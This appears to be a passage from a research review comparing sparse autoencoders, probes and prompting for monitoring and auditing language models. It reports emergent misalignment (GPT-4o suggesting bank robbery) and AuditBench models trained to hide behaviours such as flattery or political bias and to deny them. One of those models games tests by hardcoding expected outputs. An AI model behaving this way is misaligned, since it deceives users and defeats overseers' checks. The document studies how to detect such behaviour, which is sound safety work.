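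The two methods differ much more clearly in cost. A probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a prompted classifier, because it uses activations the monitored model has already computed. Using the probe alone for clear cases and sending the uncertain 8% or so to Flash gave a lower error than either method by itself. AxBench's ranking doesn't account for cost or for combining methods.

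The order *among* probes depends on the length of the input. The plain linear probe, which practically tied for first place on AxBench, misses almost every attack in a long input because it averages over all the tokens, and a 100-token harmful request makes up only about 0.01% of a 900,000-token input. The probe in the last row of the table is the same kind of linear probe but takes the highest moving average instead. It finds nearly all the attacks but also raises many more false alarms. The direction evidently contained the information, and averaging diluted it. This further supports the first assumption, but it also means that AxBench's detection scores are a poor guide to which probe will work on long inputs.

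The attention probe comes from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, which used it as a fairer baseline for SAE probes. Training it on long inputs fixed most of its problem on Gemini but made training 22 times as expensive. The rolling version gets a similar result when trained on short texts. It applies attention within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest score.

Kramár and colleagues didn't include an SAE probe in this comparison, although several of them had worked on SAEs. The omission is consistent with Google DeepMind's earlier negative results on Gemma 2, but it isn't a separate test of those results.

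### Why outsiders can't run the benchmarks

Users of a closed model can only send it text and receive text back. That is enough to measure how well a prompt steers the model, but DiffMean, probes, ReFT-r1 and SAEs all need its activations, as does SAEBench. An outside researcher could therefore get AxBench's prompting score for a closed frontier model but couldn't score the other methods to compare them with prompting.

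Developers can run the whole comparison, but they decide what to publish. Templeton and colleagues withheld the size of Claude 3 Sonnet and left the units off some plots for safety and competitive reasons. Anthropic acknowledged that its comparison of feature steering with other techniques was limited, and it hadn't tested steering vectors made from labelled examples.

Large open models offer a partial way around this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used SAEs that Goodfire had released for Llama-3.3-70B. Goodfire also released SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, so researchers could test prompting and SAEs on AxBench's concepts in both models. The two Llama versions differ in more than size, but the results would help show whether prompting keeps improving relative to SAEs well beyond 9 billion parameters.

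### Finding concepts nobody has named

AxBench and most of SAEBench's tests start with a concept that someone has already chosen. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that the negative results for SAEs all come from tasks like these, and that SAEs are much more useful for finding concepts that no one has specified in advance, such as unsuspected biases in a model's outputs.

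A method can perform worse than others at steering and still help researchers form hypotheses, because a latent only has to suggest an idea that they can check by other means. They lose a little time if the idea is wrong, but otherwise they can collect examples and train an ordinary probe to monitor for it.

The GPT-4o study is the best example from a production model. Wang and colleagues were investigating emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it malicious in general. After training on incorrect advice about car maintenance, for instance, GPT-4o answered a request for ways to make money quickly by suggesting a bank robbery. To find out what had changed, they:

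1. measured how much each of the SAE's 2.1 million latents rose in average activation after the training, over 44 prompts;
2. kept the 1,000 latents that rose most;
3. steered with each one, looking for latents that made the original model malicious and the retrained models less so, without making more than 10% of answers incoherent;
4. read the texts that activated the ten strongest.

The latent with the most control over the behaviour represented a "toxic persona". It also separated the misaligned models from the others and sometimes showed that training was going wrong before the model's sampled answers did.

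This doesn't contradict AxBench. The third step chooses latents by what they make the model do, whereas AxBench chose them by label or by how well they detected a concept. Wang and colleagues also knew that the model was misbehaving and could grade the misbehavior, so they needed only to explain it. DiffMean could have produced a direction from the same before-and-after activations, and it might have steered well, but that direction would have combined everything training changed. The SAE split the change into parts that people could examine separately.

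Those parts still need a lot of sorting. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) examined the 200 latents that changed most in each direction and found that most had no apparent connection to alignment. Many concerned prompt structure or particular tokens. But latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay became more active in every model tested, while those for refusal and empathy became less active. The researchers hand-picked about 30 latents per model for steering, which is much easier for someone who already knows the model has become malicious.

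AuditBench tests whether an investigator can identify a model's hidden behaviour without being told what it is. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama-3.3-70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. The agent had the same number of attempts with each tool, 16 per model.

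With ordinary chat alone, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using activations. It had another language model write varied document openings for the target model to continue. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of target. Steering the model with an "honesty" vector lowered success to 22.3%, partly because the steered model produced false confessions.

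SAEs did help with one model that was biased against AI regulation. With the SAE, the agent saw latents related to AI governance and criticism of government, and it identified the bias in 8 of 16 attempts, compared with 1 of 16 without the SAE. Two of the text-based tools reached 15 of 16. A gap as large as 8 versus 1 would arise by luck about once in 130 comparisons, so finding one among 56 models isn't strong evidence on its own, but the latents make the improvement believable.

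So far, individual cases support the claim that SAEs are especially powerful for discovery better than comparisons do. But AuditBench gave SAEs a harder task than Wang and colleagues did. Its SAE tool gave the agent the altered model's latents on 50 generic prompts without comparing them to the original model's, which would have revealed what had changed.

The agent also failed to follow up on some good clues. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that just returned the expected test results. The agent saw SAE latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but it asked general questions about puzzles and code and never found the cheating. A person or a stronger agent might have made the connection, so SAEs' low score on AuditBench is partly due to the agent using them.
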